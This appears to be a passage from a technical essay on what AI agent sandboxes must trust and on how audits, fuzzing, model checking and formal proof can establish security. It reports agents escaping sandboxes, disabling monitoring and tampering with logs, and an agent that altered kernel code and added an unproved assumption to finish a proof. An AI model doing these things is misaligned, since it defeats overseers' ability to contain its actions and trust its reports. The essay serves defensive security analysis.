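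To judge each flaw, they imagined a bug-free application that needs the network, stored files and the display. Two of them separately rated how much an attacker could harm this application by using the flaw, assuming the worst case that the flaw's description allowed. The third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little public information to rate, leaving 112.

| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
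|---|---|---|
| Removes the danger to the application | 33 | 29% |
| Removes it only if the kernel also has a proof of correctness | 12 | 11% |
| Strong reduction: the attacker can only deny the application a service | 19 | 17% |
| Weak reduction: the attacker can still read or alter some of its data | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

A flaw in a driver for wireless USB devices belongs to the first group. In Linux it could give an attacker control of the whole kernel, but in the imagined system the attacker would control only that driver, which can communicate with little besides the Wi-Fi server. The second group includes a mistake in how some phones handled memory permissions, a job that any kernel must do itself. A flaw in a touchscreen driver is in the last group, because the driver could reach hardware that let an attacker replace the phone's startup software.

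Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96 per cent of the flaws would no longer be critical, but that figure counts the weakly reduced group as a success. To someone protecting an SSH key, a flaw that gives an attacker control of the file system server is as bad as one that gives them control of the kernel, since either can read the key. The 40 per cent in the first two rows is a safer estimate of what the design would eliminate, and the paper gives a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points.

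At least one of the raters, Heiser, also had a large stake in the design they were judging. In his blog post *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), he writes that he has spent about 25 years improving microkernels, culminating in seL4. The study does not report how often the first two raters disagreed, and one of its examples shows how much the ratings depend on judgement. The text treats a flaw in the ext4 file system as a threat only to availability, on the grounds that a careful application would encrypt its files, but the results table also lists the flaw as a threat to confidentiality and integrity.

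Biggs and colleagues consider an operating system that would do everything Linux can on top of seL4. Nobody had built such a system, so they count the Linux flaws it would remove but not the new ones its servers and their interfaces would introduce. They acknowledge that isolating all the services might prove impractical, but consider this a low to medium risk because the microkernel systems QNX and Minix already do it.

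The sample may not represent the flaws that matter most to an agent sandbox. The scoring system gives higher scores to flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely, but a hostile test suite is already running on the machine. Judging by their identification numbers, 74 of the 115 flaws also date from 2016 or 2017.

The study is nevertheless good evidence for one part of the argument. Under a microkernel, the USB driver would still be faulty and the operating system as a whole might have as many lines as before, but fewer guarantees would depend on the driver. The drawback is that each request to a server needs four switches between user and kernel mode instead of two, plus two switches between processes. Biggs and colleagues put a round trip at 500 to 800 processor cycles, well under a microsecond.

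### What designers put on the list

Agent runtimes have their own trusted parts, and designers disagree on what to include. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime in which an agent can acquire new tools without acquiring new rights. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mandatory layer that checks what an agent reads, remembers and does. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes building control of agents into operating systems. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) reviews attacks on agents.

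| Source | Trusted | Not trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Runtime managers, file and network providers, accepted plug-in modules, Python interpreter, database, host operating system, the human who approves requests | Model output, skills, tools the agent writes, repository contents, remote data |
| Zou and colleagues | Registry that issues agent identities, local "agent kernel", adapters for models, tools and storage, Linux's eBPF subsystem, cryptography | Outside content, messages from other agents, tools that may be malicious |
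| *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* | Policy engine, permission checks, sandbox controls, audit system, state management | Language models, retrieval models, summarisers, classifiers |
| *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* | Model weights, system prompt, sandboxes, stored secrets, index of private documents | User input, outside content, output of plug-ins and tools |

Zhang is the most candid about trusting ordinary software, listing the Python interpreter and the database, which a count of the project's own lines of code would leave out. The list also includes an administrator who can edit the database directly, since that person could alter the records of what an agent did.

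The list from Zou and colleagues looks shorter partly because it names only one subsystem of the Linux kernel, eBPF. eBPF lets a privileged program load small checks into the kernel, and AgentKernel uses it to limit which files and network addresses a tool can reach. But a flaw in an unrelated driver could let an attacker disable those checks. Zou and colleagues assume elsewhere that nobody has compromised the host kernel, which makes the whole kernel part of the TCB.

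A narrow interface can make a trusted computing base (TCB) look smaller than it is. An agent can reach AgentKernel through only three adapters, which makes the interface easier to audit. The paper warns that this does not make the TCB small, because the code behind the adapters that checks identity, input, memory and actions is all trusted too.

### Features, plug-ins and policies

An optional convenience can enlarge the trusted base. Agent libOS has a graphical interface that a developer might turn on just to see what the agent is doing. It runs on Electron, a framework for building desktop programs with web browser technology. Zhang notes that turning the interface on adds Electron, the interface's own files and the suppliers of all its dependencies to the TCB, because the interface can reach the controls reserved for the human operator.

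Making a sandbox more convenient can also make its existing trusted code more critical. In Commey's tests, ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. One workflow failed because it ran a Python script that starts another program, and ZTAC forbids programs started by its broker from creating new processes. Developers routinely run such scripts, so they would probably ask for an exception. But the ban is one of two defences against a program that swaps one directory for another after the broker checks a path and before it uses it. The swap succeeded in all ten trials with neither defence, and never succeeded with at least one in place. Lifting the ban would leave the broker's own path-handling code as the only defence.

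Plug-ins add code that the runtime's developers did not write. Agent libOS loads some of them into the runtime as Python modules. Zhang says these modules expand the TCB even though loading one gives no agent a new permission. Agent libOS also runs local MCP servers as ordinary programs under the host account. The runtime checks the agent's requests to such a server, but nothing confines the server itself.

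Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents that pick up new instructions as they work to programs that load new code while running. The usual defence for such programs is to add another boundary between the trusted base and the loaded code. Web browsers, for example, restrict which scripts a page may load and what data each script can read. These restrictions work because the browser can identify the address each script came from and the site's owner decides which scripts to include. An agent often has no information about where the instructions it finds came from or whether anyone approved them.

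Policy languages grow because more precise rules let designers grant fewer permissions, but trusted code has to read and apply each rule correctly. ZTAC has 26 default rules for file paths. Its broker applies the first matching rule, while the macOS sandbox applies the last, so ZTAC reverses the order when it translates the rules for the sandbox. Commey checked 52 cases and found that the broker and the sandbox both behaved as intended. However, an earlier version of the translator copied file names into the sandbox's policy without marking them as plain text, so an agent could widen its own permissions by choosing a file name that the sandbox would read as a rule.

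In Agent libOS's current format for task limits, an empty list of permitted outside effects means that the agent may cause none. In the previous format, it meant no restriction. The code that converts old policies has to preserve the old meaning, and a mistake there could swap the two meanings.

Zou and colleagues limit the damage from a bad policy by giving an agent only the permissions that its developer, its operator and the rules for the current situation all allow. If the operator's policy allows too much, the developer's may still prevent harm. The code that computes this overlap still has to be correct, but it is much simpler than the policies.

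### Programs that open the agent's files

A trusted base can also grow when nobody changes the sandbox. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (July 2026), Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel reported crossing the sandbox boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, they succeeded because a trusted program outside the sandbox acted on something the agent had written.

An editor may automatically run parts of an open project with the developer's full rights. If the agent can write those parts, the guarantee that its code cannot read the developer's SSH key depends on the editor. It also depends on any other program that later acts on the project's files, including programs the developer has not yet installed. A line count for the sandbox leaves out the editor and all of these other programs.

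Commey included eight attacks of this kind in ZTAC's tests. A setup modelled on deployed agents, with a list of permitted tools and a sandbox around each command, stopped none of them. ZTAC blocked three and held five for human review. Commey did not test the commercial products, so the comparison applies only to the general design. ZTAC relies on a list of files that other programs are known to run or take instructions from, and the agent needs approval to write to most of them. As with other blocklists, somebody has to update it when an editor gains a new feature.

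### Language models as judges

Designers increasingly ask a language model to decide whether text is hostile or whether an action matches the user's request. Fixed rules are bad at such questions. AgentKernel uses one model to look for hidden instructions in incoming content that has passed simpler filters. It uses another to judge ambiguous or high-impact actions, and this second model can refer the decision to a human.

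Christodorescu and colleagues object to using a model as a trusted component because it is probabilistic and opaque. They contrast it with a processor feature that stops programs from running data as code. Software defences can build on that feature only because it works every time. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and no one can prove that it will always enforce a policy. Its makers also cannot fully explain its answers. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a component.

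Estimating flaws from the number of lines of code does not help with a model either. The program that runs a model may be short, but the model's answers come from billions of numerical weights, so a programmer cannot fix a wrong answer by correcting a line of code. Further training may fix one error while leaving similar ones or creating others.

Whether such a model belongs to the TCB depends on the guarantee, as it does for the agent's own model. In AgentKernel, the eBPF checks limit a tool's access to files even if the judging model wrongly approves an action. But a guarantee that hidden instructions never reach the agent depends on the filtering model. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who understands how the filtering model decides can write text that gets past it, yet their formal list of trusted parts includes neither this model nor the judging model.

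*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* places all classifiers outside the TCB but accepts that some policies may rely on them, for instance to decide which data is sensitive. A classifier that a policy relies on is in the TCB for that policy, even if the architecture places it outside, because its errors can cause the policy to be violated. If a policy forbids sending confidential documents and the classifier labels one as harmless, the policy engine will correctly apply the rule for harmless documents and send it.

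Zhang gives the classifier in Agent libOS less power. It is off by default, and its output format has no field for approving a request. It can raise concerns, which may send the request to a human, but it cannot grant a permission that the fixed rules deny. In one optional mode, the runtime can approve certain low-risk reads without asking anybody if they satisfy every fixed rule and the classifier has raised no concerns. If the classifier misses a problem in that mode, the user may not get to review the request, but the agent still cannot gain access that the rules forbid.

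## What each audit method can establish

A fixed rule that overrides a classifier's mistakes helps only if the code that applies the rule is correct, so someone has to check that code. A reviewer who reads it for a week without finding a problem can report only that they found no flaw. The developer wants a stronger assurance that no flaw in the code would let a test suite read the SSH key, whatever input hostile code sends.

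Suppose a 100,000-line runtime contains one exploitable flaw on average, as in the earlier arithmetic, and a reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of noticing each flaw. After the developers fix what the reviewer noticed, an average of half a flaw remains, and the chance that none remains rises from 37 to 61 per cent. A second reviewer who catches half of the rest would raise it to 78 per cent, provided the two don't overlook the same things. Further reviews bring the figure closer to 100 per cent, but only a method that covers all inputs can reach it, and most methods cover only a sample.

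### Reading the code

A manual audit needs the source code and a clear statement of the guarantee. It produces a list of flaws and the reviewer's opinion of the rest of the code. Reviewers can notice any kind of mistake, including a flawed design, but they read slowly.

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when they reviewed more than 200 lines at a time. The article does not describe the study's methods, which are in a book. The larger pieces of code may have had fewer defects per line, but reviewer overload seems the more likely explanation. An unsigned note on Cacher, a site for sharing code snippets, appears to summarise the same study. According to the note, reviewers detect defects best at under 300 lines an hour and should stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The note is a weak source for an exact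 figure, but even a threefold error would not change the overall conclusion.

At 300 lines an hour, a reviewer who does two 90-minute sessions a day reads 900 lines a day.

| Code | Lines | Reading time | Working days for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH's monitor in 2003 | 900 | 3 hours | 1 |
| Supervisor about the size of Sandlock | 7,000 | 23 hours | 8 |
| Undivided agent runtime | 100,000 | 333 hours | 111 |
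| Linux kernel in 2018 | 26 million | 86,667 hours | 28,889, or about 131 years |

Developers also change the code during a review. If a program has N lines, a reviewer reads r lines a month and the developers change c lines a month, the review takes about N/(r − c) months, and it never ends if c is at least as large as r. On the schedule above, r is about 16,500. If the developers change 5 per cent of the 100,000-line runtime each month, the review takes nearly nine months instead of six, and at 17 per cent it never ends. If 1 per cent of the 2018 kernel changed each month, reading the changes alone would occupy 16 reviewers full time.

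These percentages are illustrative, but agent software does change quickly. The pull request that gave Codex its message channel on Windows added 1,656 lines, which would take nearly two days to read. The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes reviewers need to reread only the changed lines, when a change to one function can break an assumption that another function relies on.

One person can reread a small helper in full after every release, which is a strong practical argument for privilege separation. But a small size does not make this review reliable. Jodeit reported flaws in OpenSSH's monitor twelve years after OpenSSH adopted privilege separation, and Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC, whose 3,164 lines a reviewer could have read in four days.

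### A source audit of an agent runtime

Static analysis tools search source code for known patterns of mistakes without running it, which is much faster than reading the code. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this approach on OpenClaw in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*. They focused on the code between the model and the machine, which builds prompts, interprets the model's output, loads add-ons, writes to memory, makes network requests and checks permissions.

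All these parts run with the full rights of the user who started the agent, so a local agent runtime has no internal privilege boundary to contain a fault in any one of them. This is a premise of the study, not a finding, but it is consistent with what Pirch and colleagues found in four products. Without such a boundary, the runtime can be unsafe even when each part works as designed. For example, a harmless add-on is no protection if the loader runs setup code before it checks permissions, and a sandbox around shell commands doesn't help if the code that chooses a tool's path can choose one outside the sandbox.

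The audit started from the 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between January 31 and May 15, 2026, almost six a day. Zhang and colleagues recovered the vulnerable code for 446 of them, of which 12 were critical and 134 high in severity. Authorisation bypass was the most common type, with 77 cases. The team used the 229 advisories from before April to write search rules for two tools, Semgrep and CodeQL, and kept the 217 later ones to test the rules.

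| Tool | Later flaws detected with standard rules | With the added rules for agent runtimes |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The standard rules look for mistakes typical of web applications. Semgrep's standard rules found none of the 15 flaws that involved following symbolic links, while the new rules found 13. This mistake also affected runc, bubblewrap and Firecracker's jailer. However, the scoring was generous because it counted a flaw as detected if a tool reported anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw, even if the report concerned a different line and a different problem. The benchmark also contains only flaws that were already known.

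The results were much worse on OpenClaw's complete code as of June 5, 2026, which had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files. Semgrep with the new rules reported 3,473 possible flaws, and CodeQL reported 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 reports from each tool and judged three in each sample, or 12 per cent, to be real examples of the pattern. Those six were not necessarily exploitable. If checking a report takes ten minutes, working through Semgrep's list would take about 580 hours, longer than reading the 100,000-line runtime in the table. All six correct reports came from narrow rules, so a team could start with those rules.

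Some flaws have no visible pattern. Code that uses an incomplete list of forbidden items looks the same as correct code. The new rules detected only 37.5 per cent of such flaws with Semgrep and 50 per cent with CodeQL. To find the rest, a tool would need a separate statement of what the list should contain.

### Fuzzing and model checking

A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on random or malformed input and reports any input that makes it crash or fail a check. The method suits large programs because nobody has to understand the code first. Lefeuvre and colleagues tested internal boundaries in a similar way. A fuzzer's reports are convincing because each includes an input that reproduces the failure. If it reports nothing, developers know only that the inputs it tried caused no failure it could detect.

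A case from Amazon's implementation of the network protocol QUIC shows how little a fuzzing run without failures can establish. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that calculates how much data fits into the space left in a packet. The calculation is awkward because the field that records the data's length can grow from one byte to two. A fuzzer ran the function 16,777,216 times in a little over ten minutes and found no failure. Kani, a model checker for Rust programs, took 20 seconds to find a failure close to the point where the field grows.

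The fuzzer's 16.8 million runs cover about one in a trillion of the possible values of a single 64-bit number. Fuzzers do better than this suggests because they favour inputs that reach new code, but here nothing steered the fuzzer towards the failing inputs. However, it found another bug in the same project in under a minute, and Kani found that bug in 2.8 seconds.

To use Kani, a developer writes a short program, here called a proof test, that specifies the function to check and the inputs to consider. Kani translates the code and the conditions it must meet into a logical formula, and a solver searches for an input that violates a condition. If the solver proves that none exists, the conditions hold for all the specified inputs. Kani checks for crashes, arithmetic overflows and many memory errors by default.

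Loops are the main difficulty. By default, Kani copies the body of a loop as many times as the loop might run, and the resulting formula can be too large to solve. Firecracker's rate limiter, which caps a virtual machine's disk and network traffic, uses Euclid's algorithm to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The algorithm replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a mod b) until b is zero. For 64-bit numbers this takes at most 93 rounds, so 94 copies are enough, but Kani had not finished checking them after an hour.

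The alternative is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and stays true after every round. For Euclid's algorithm, the invariant is that a is positive and that a and b have the same common divisors as the two original numbers. Kani took 0.54 seconds to check that the invariant holds at the start and that one arbitrary round preserves it, which covers any number of rounds.

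However, the solver could not prove the last step, that the result divides both original numbers. Delmas and colleagues therefore settled for the weaker conclusion that the result is positive, which would also be true of a function that always returned 1. Anybody who hears that this function has been "verified" would need to know which property was proved.

### Kani on Firecracker

Firecracker's developers have used Kani since 2022. Their 34 proof tests cover parts of two components, run on every code change and take 21 minutes in total.

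One Firecracker component checked with Kani is the rate limiter, whose behaviour depends on exactly when the program reads the clock. An ordinary test cannot try every possible timing, so the proof tests replace the clock with one that may return any sequence of times that never goes backwards. Kani found several bugs in the rate limiter. The most significant was a rounding error that let a virtual machine exceed its limit by up to 0.01 per cent. The other component handles requests to the simulated devices. Its tests let the guest's memory contain anything, as it might if an attacker controlled the guest. Kani found that a guest could crash Firecracker during startup by giving a certain kind of invalid address. Testing and fuzzing had missed both the rounding error and the crash.

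These bugs were minor compared with an escape, but finding them in heavily used code suggests the method is useful. Kani doesn't handle concurrent code, and its proofs hold only if the substitutes that developers supply for real functions, such as the artificial clock, are accurate. If a developer writes contradictory assumptions about the inputs, no input can satisfy them, so every proof succeeds. Years of checking with Kani also did not prevent Firecracker's memory error in the code that connects devices to the guest, or the jailer's mistake with symbolic links, presumably because the 34 tests did not cover either case.

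Model checking has since spread to much larger code. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes a project that started in November 2024 to check about 34,000 functions for undefined behaviour, which means operations, such as invalid memory accesses, after which the language guarantees nothing. Firecracker and Sandlock are both written in Rust, so flaws in this library could affect them. A new version of the library comes out every six weeks, and people could not write specifications fast enough. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, the number of handwritten specifications levelled off around October 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of the functions.

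The team at AWS that develops Kani then built a tool that writes proof tests automatically. It produced 16,748 tests, which take 69 minutes to run. These tests can check that a function doesn't crash or misuse memory for any possible input, but not that it gives the right answer, because they have no specification of what the function should do.

### Proof of a whole kernel

A full proof shows that an entire program meets a specification, which is a mathematical description of what the program must do. A fairly small program called a proof checker verifies every step, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

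The seL4 microkernel showed that such a proof was feasible for a real kernel. Its proof first connected the specification to the C code and later to the compiled program. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), later proofs also established confidentiality and integrity, meaning that information and changes pass between programs only where the access rules allow. The guarantee about the SSH key is of this kind.

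*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) lists limits of the seL4 proof. The verified version runs on a single processor core and checks for interrupts only at a few points. The proof makes assumptions about the hardware that translates memory addresses, without modelling it. It also leaves out direct memory access, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. The proof alone therefore cannot rule out damage to the kernel on a machine where a faulty driver can direct a device to any address.

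In Kaashoek and Zeldovich's project, AI agents wrote the proofs for xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof covers several cores running at once, interrupts at any moment, direct memory access by the disk and sudden power failures. It applies to the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof and supporting definitions. It uncovered ten bugs in the kernel, one in a program supplied with it, one in the standard model of the processor, and one in a tool that translates this model. One of the kernel bugs directly affected isolation. The kernel did not make the processor discard old instructions before running a new program, so a process could execute leftover code from an earlier one.

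The main theorem describes what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem also covers a simple sandbox for unverified programs, which blocks the system calls for opening, creating and deleting files. A program in this sandbox cannot corrupt the kernel or change any file except one that it received already open.

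The theorem does not cover what the sandboxed program prints, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich state that their proofs do not rule out data leaks between processes. The theorem would therefore still hold if the program displayed the SSH key. The sandbox should prevent this, because the program cannot open the key file, but the theorem does not guarantee that, or that the system will keep responding.

A proof also depends on its model of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used 77 small tests to compare their model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor design, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, their modeled disk carried out requests in the order received, but the emulated disk could reorder them. They corrected the model and repaired the proof. Such tests make the assumptions more credible, but they cover only some cases.

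Verified code is also entering commercial clouds. AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine* announces a small trusted component, written in Rust, that runs beneath the hypervisor and isolates virtual machines from one another and from the hypervisor. AWS planned for its verification from the start. The component controls the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can access, so memory isolation depends on much less code than a whole hypervisor.

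### Attacking the finished system

Source audits and proofs examine code as its developers wrote it, but a sandbox can also fail because of how it was installed. A review of Firecracker's source would not have shown that self-hosted E2B ran it as root. Adversarial testers attack a complete installation with its real settings and report the attacks that work. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel found their sandbox escapes this way, mostly through programs that a review of the sandbox's code would have skipped.

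Failed attacks are weak evidence of safety. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1 per cent of such attempts would succeed. An agent that starts dozens of commands a minute could make 300 attempts in 15 minutes. The figure also applies only to attackers like the testers, and a more capable model may try something they did not think of.

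In their introduction to Airlock, Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines by exploiting bugs and wrong settings, as well as an OpenAI report of several escapes during training. They add that later audits found agents that had disabled monitoring or tampered with logs. A tester who uses an agent as the attacker therefore needs to keep the records where the agent cannot change them. Otherwise, the agent may succeed and make the attack look like a failure.

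Attestation establishes which software a remote machine is running. The machine's hardware or firmware computes a hash of the software at startup. A verifier receives a signed statement containing the hash and a fresh random value, which shows that the statement is not an old copy. The verifier then compares the hash with the expected one. In Airlock, the hash covers the kernel and its startup options, among other things.

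A matching hash shows that the machine started with the expected software, including any flaws in it. If an attacker takes over a program after startup, the hash stays the same. Attestation is most useful alongside an audit, since it can show that the audited version is the one that started. It would work particularly well with a proof like the one for xv6, which is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel.

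### How AI has changed the cost of proof

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a language model proved 38 per cent of a sample of theorems about FSCQ, a verified file system. A year later, agents wrote the complete proof for xv6, which also contains a file system. The results are not directly comparable, because the agents working on xv6 had months of expert guidance.

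The two researchers on the xv6 project spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, not counting rented computers and their own time. They typed 6,058 prompts, half of them no longer than 13 words. They had to supply most of the important ideas, because the agents were bad at finding suitable abstractions and at reasoning about concurrency. Several times an agent spent days adding definitions without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers threw the work away and started again with a more precise goal.

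The xv6 proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for each line of the kernel. Delmas and colleagues cite a ratio of about five to one for projects in Verus, another verification tool for Rust. A human team could not maintain 1.6 million lines of proof. For xv6, the length mostly adds computing time, and checking everything takes 81 minutes.

Using agents to maintain proofs also helps reviewers keep up with developers. Even a small edit to xv6 moves instructions around in the compiled kernel and breaks many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proofs 26 times. In the 25 cases they could measure, an agent typically needed 35 minutes, and the slowest update took 12.2 hours. At 300 lines an hour, a person would need 22 hours to reread the kernel.

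*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports that one researcher directed a small group of AI agents for five weeks and produced machine-checked work on everything from application code to a processor design sent for manufacture. Human attention went to the statements and designs, and no person reviewed the proofs. This is one researcher's account of his own project, but whether a proof checker accepts a proof doesn't depend on who reports the result.

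AI also produces new systems code that nobody has proved correct. *OSFoundry* (2026) describes agents that built a complete operating system from written specifications. The system boots and passes its functional tests. The agents compiled it, ran it and reviewed it against the specifications, but wrote no machine-checked proofs. Functional tests mostly exercise what ordinary users do, and Saltzer and Schroeder argued that ordinary use does not reveal unwanted access paths.

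AI can help find flaws by writing down what code is supposed to do. Delmas and colleagues had a coding assistant draft specifications for Hifitime, a library that handles dates and times in spacecraft software. Kani then found six previously unknown bugs. In one case, the code subtracted where it should have added, and an existing test checked for the wrong answer, so correcting the code would have made the test fail.

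### Whether trusted code still has to be small

Anderson wanted the reference monitor to be small so that people could analyse it completely. If agents can prove 6,657 lines correct in about three months and repair the proof in an afternoon, that reason for keeping trusted code small looks weaker. Proved code is largely outside the trusted computing base, because the guarantee depends instead on the specification, the proof checker and the hardware model. A designer could then use a larger monitor with more precise rules.

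Someone still has to read the specification, which may be long. The xv6 theorem about the screen rests on 4,627 lines of definitions, which describe the memory, the devices, the initial disk and the permitted output. Reading them at the same speed as before would take about 15 hours, only 7 fewer than reading the kernel. Another 21,212 lines model the processor. Many projects can share that model, but it also contained a bug.

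The comparison improves for larger programs if their specifications grow more slowly than their code. Of the 4,627 lines, only 1,591 describe the permitted behaviour, and most of the others would stay the same if the kernel gained a faster file system. But new user-visible features need new specifications. A supervisor that handles five protocols needs a correct description of all five, even if the proof takes little effort.

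A specification can also be wrong in a way that makes the proof easy. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned that their theorem about surviving crashes was empty. It assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so nothing that happened before a crash could matter. The proof checker had correctly accepted the theorem because it followed from its assumptions. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full, and they learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished. On another occasion, an agent could not prove a function correct because the function had a bug, so it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption.

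The proof checker can print the assumptions behind a theorem, which exposes the second kind of problem. Finding the first kind requires a person who understands what the theorem should say. Kani had a similar limitation in the Hifitime work. It exposed the assistant's three failed drafts because they took too long to check or did not compile, but it would have accepted a draft that was true and useless.

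Designers can at least prevent agents from obtaining a certificate by changing the theorem they must prove. *LARK* (2026) does this for small programs that run on graphics processors. The task fixes the theorem before any agent sees the program, and the agent may only supply the proof. If the agent misunderstands the program, the proof fails. The person who set the theorem may still have specified the wrong property.

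Some trusted parts of an agent sandbox cannot be completely specified. A proof can show that a launcher hides every directory on a list, but not that the list includes every place where a developer keeps credentials. Nor can a proof show that a model correctly recognises hostile instructions, because nobody has a formal definition of them. Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps little with these parts, and keeping the parts few and simple still matters as much as it did in 1972.

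For the parts that have a specification, the number of lines matters less and the width of the interface matters more as proofs become easier to produce. In an hour or two, a person could read a description of the few requests that OpenSSH's monitor accepts. A flexible request language would need a much longer description, with more room for mistakes that no proof checker can catch.

| Method | Size of code it has reached | What it can assure | What it leaves open |
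|---|---|---|---|
| Manual source audit | A few thousand lines in a week or two | A competent person looked at the code and the design and found no remaining flaw | Anything the reviewer missed, and later changes |
| Static analysis | 16,433 files of OpenClaw | The code contains few or no matches for known patterns, once somebody has checked the reports | New kinds of flaws, and rules that are missing or wrong |
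| Fuzzing | Large programs | The inputs tried caused no detectable failure | All other inputs |
| Model checking | Parts of Firecracker; 16,748 automatic proof tests for Rust's standard library | The stated conditions hold for all inputs that the proof test allows | Code without proof tests, concurrent code in Kani's case, and conditions that say too little |
| Full proof | seL4, about 9,000 lines; xv6, 6,657 lines | The whole program meets its specification, if the hardware behaves as the model says | Mistakes in the specification or the model, and properties that nobody stated |
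| Adversarial testing | Complete commercial products | The attacks tried did not work on this installation | Other attacks, more capable attackers and other settings |
| Attestation | Any size, because it compares hashes | The machine started with the expected software | Whether that software is correct, and whether an attacker has since taken it over |
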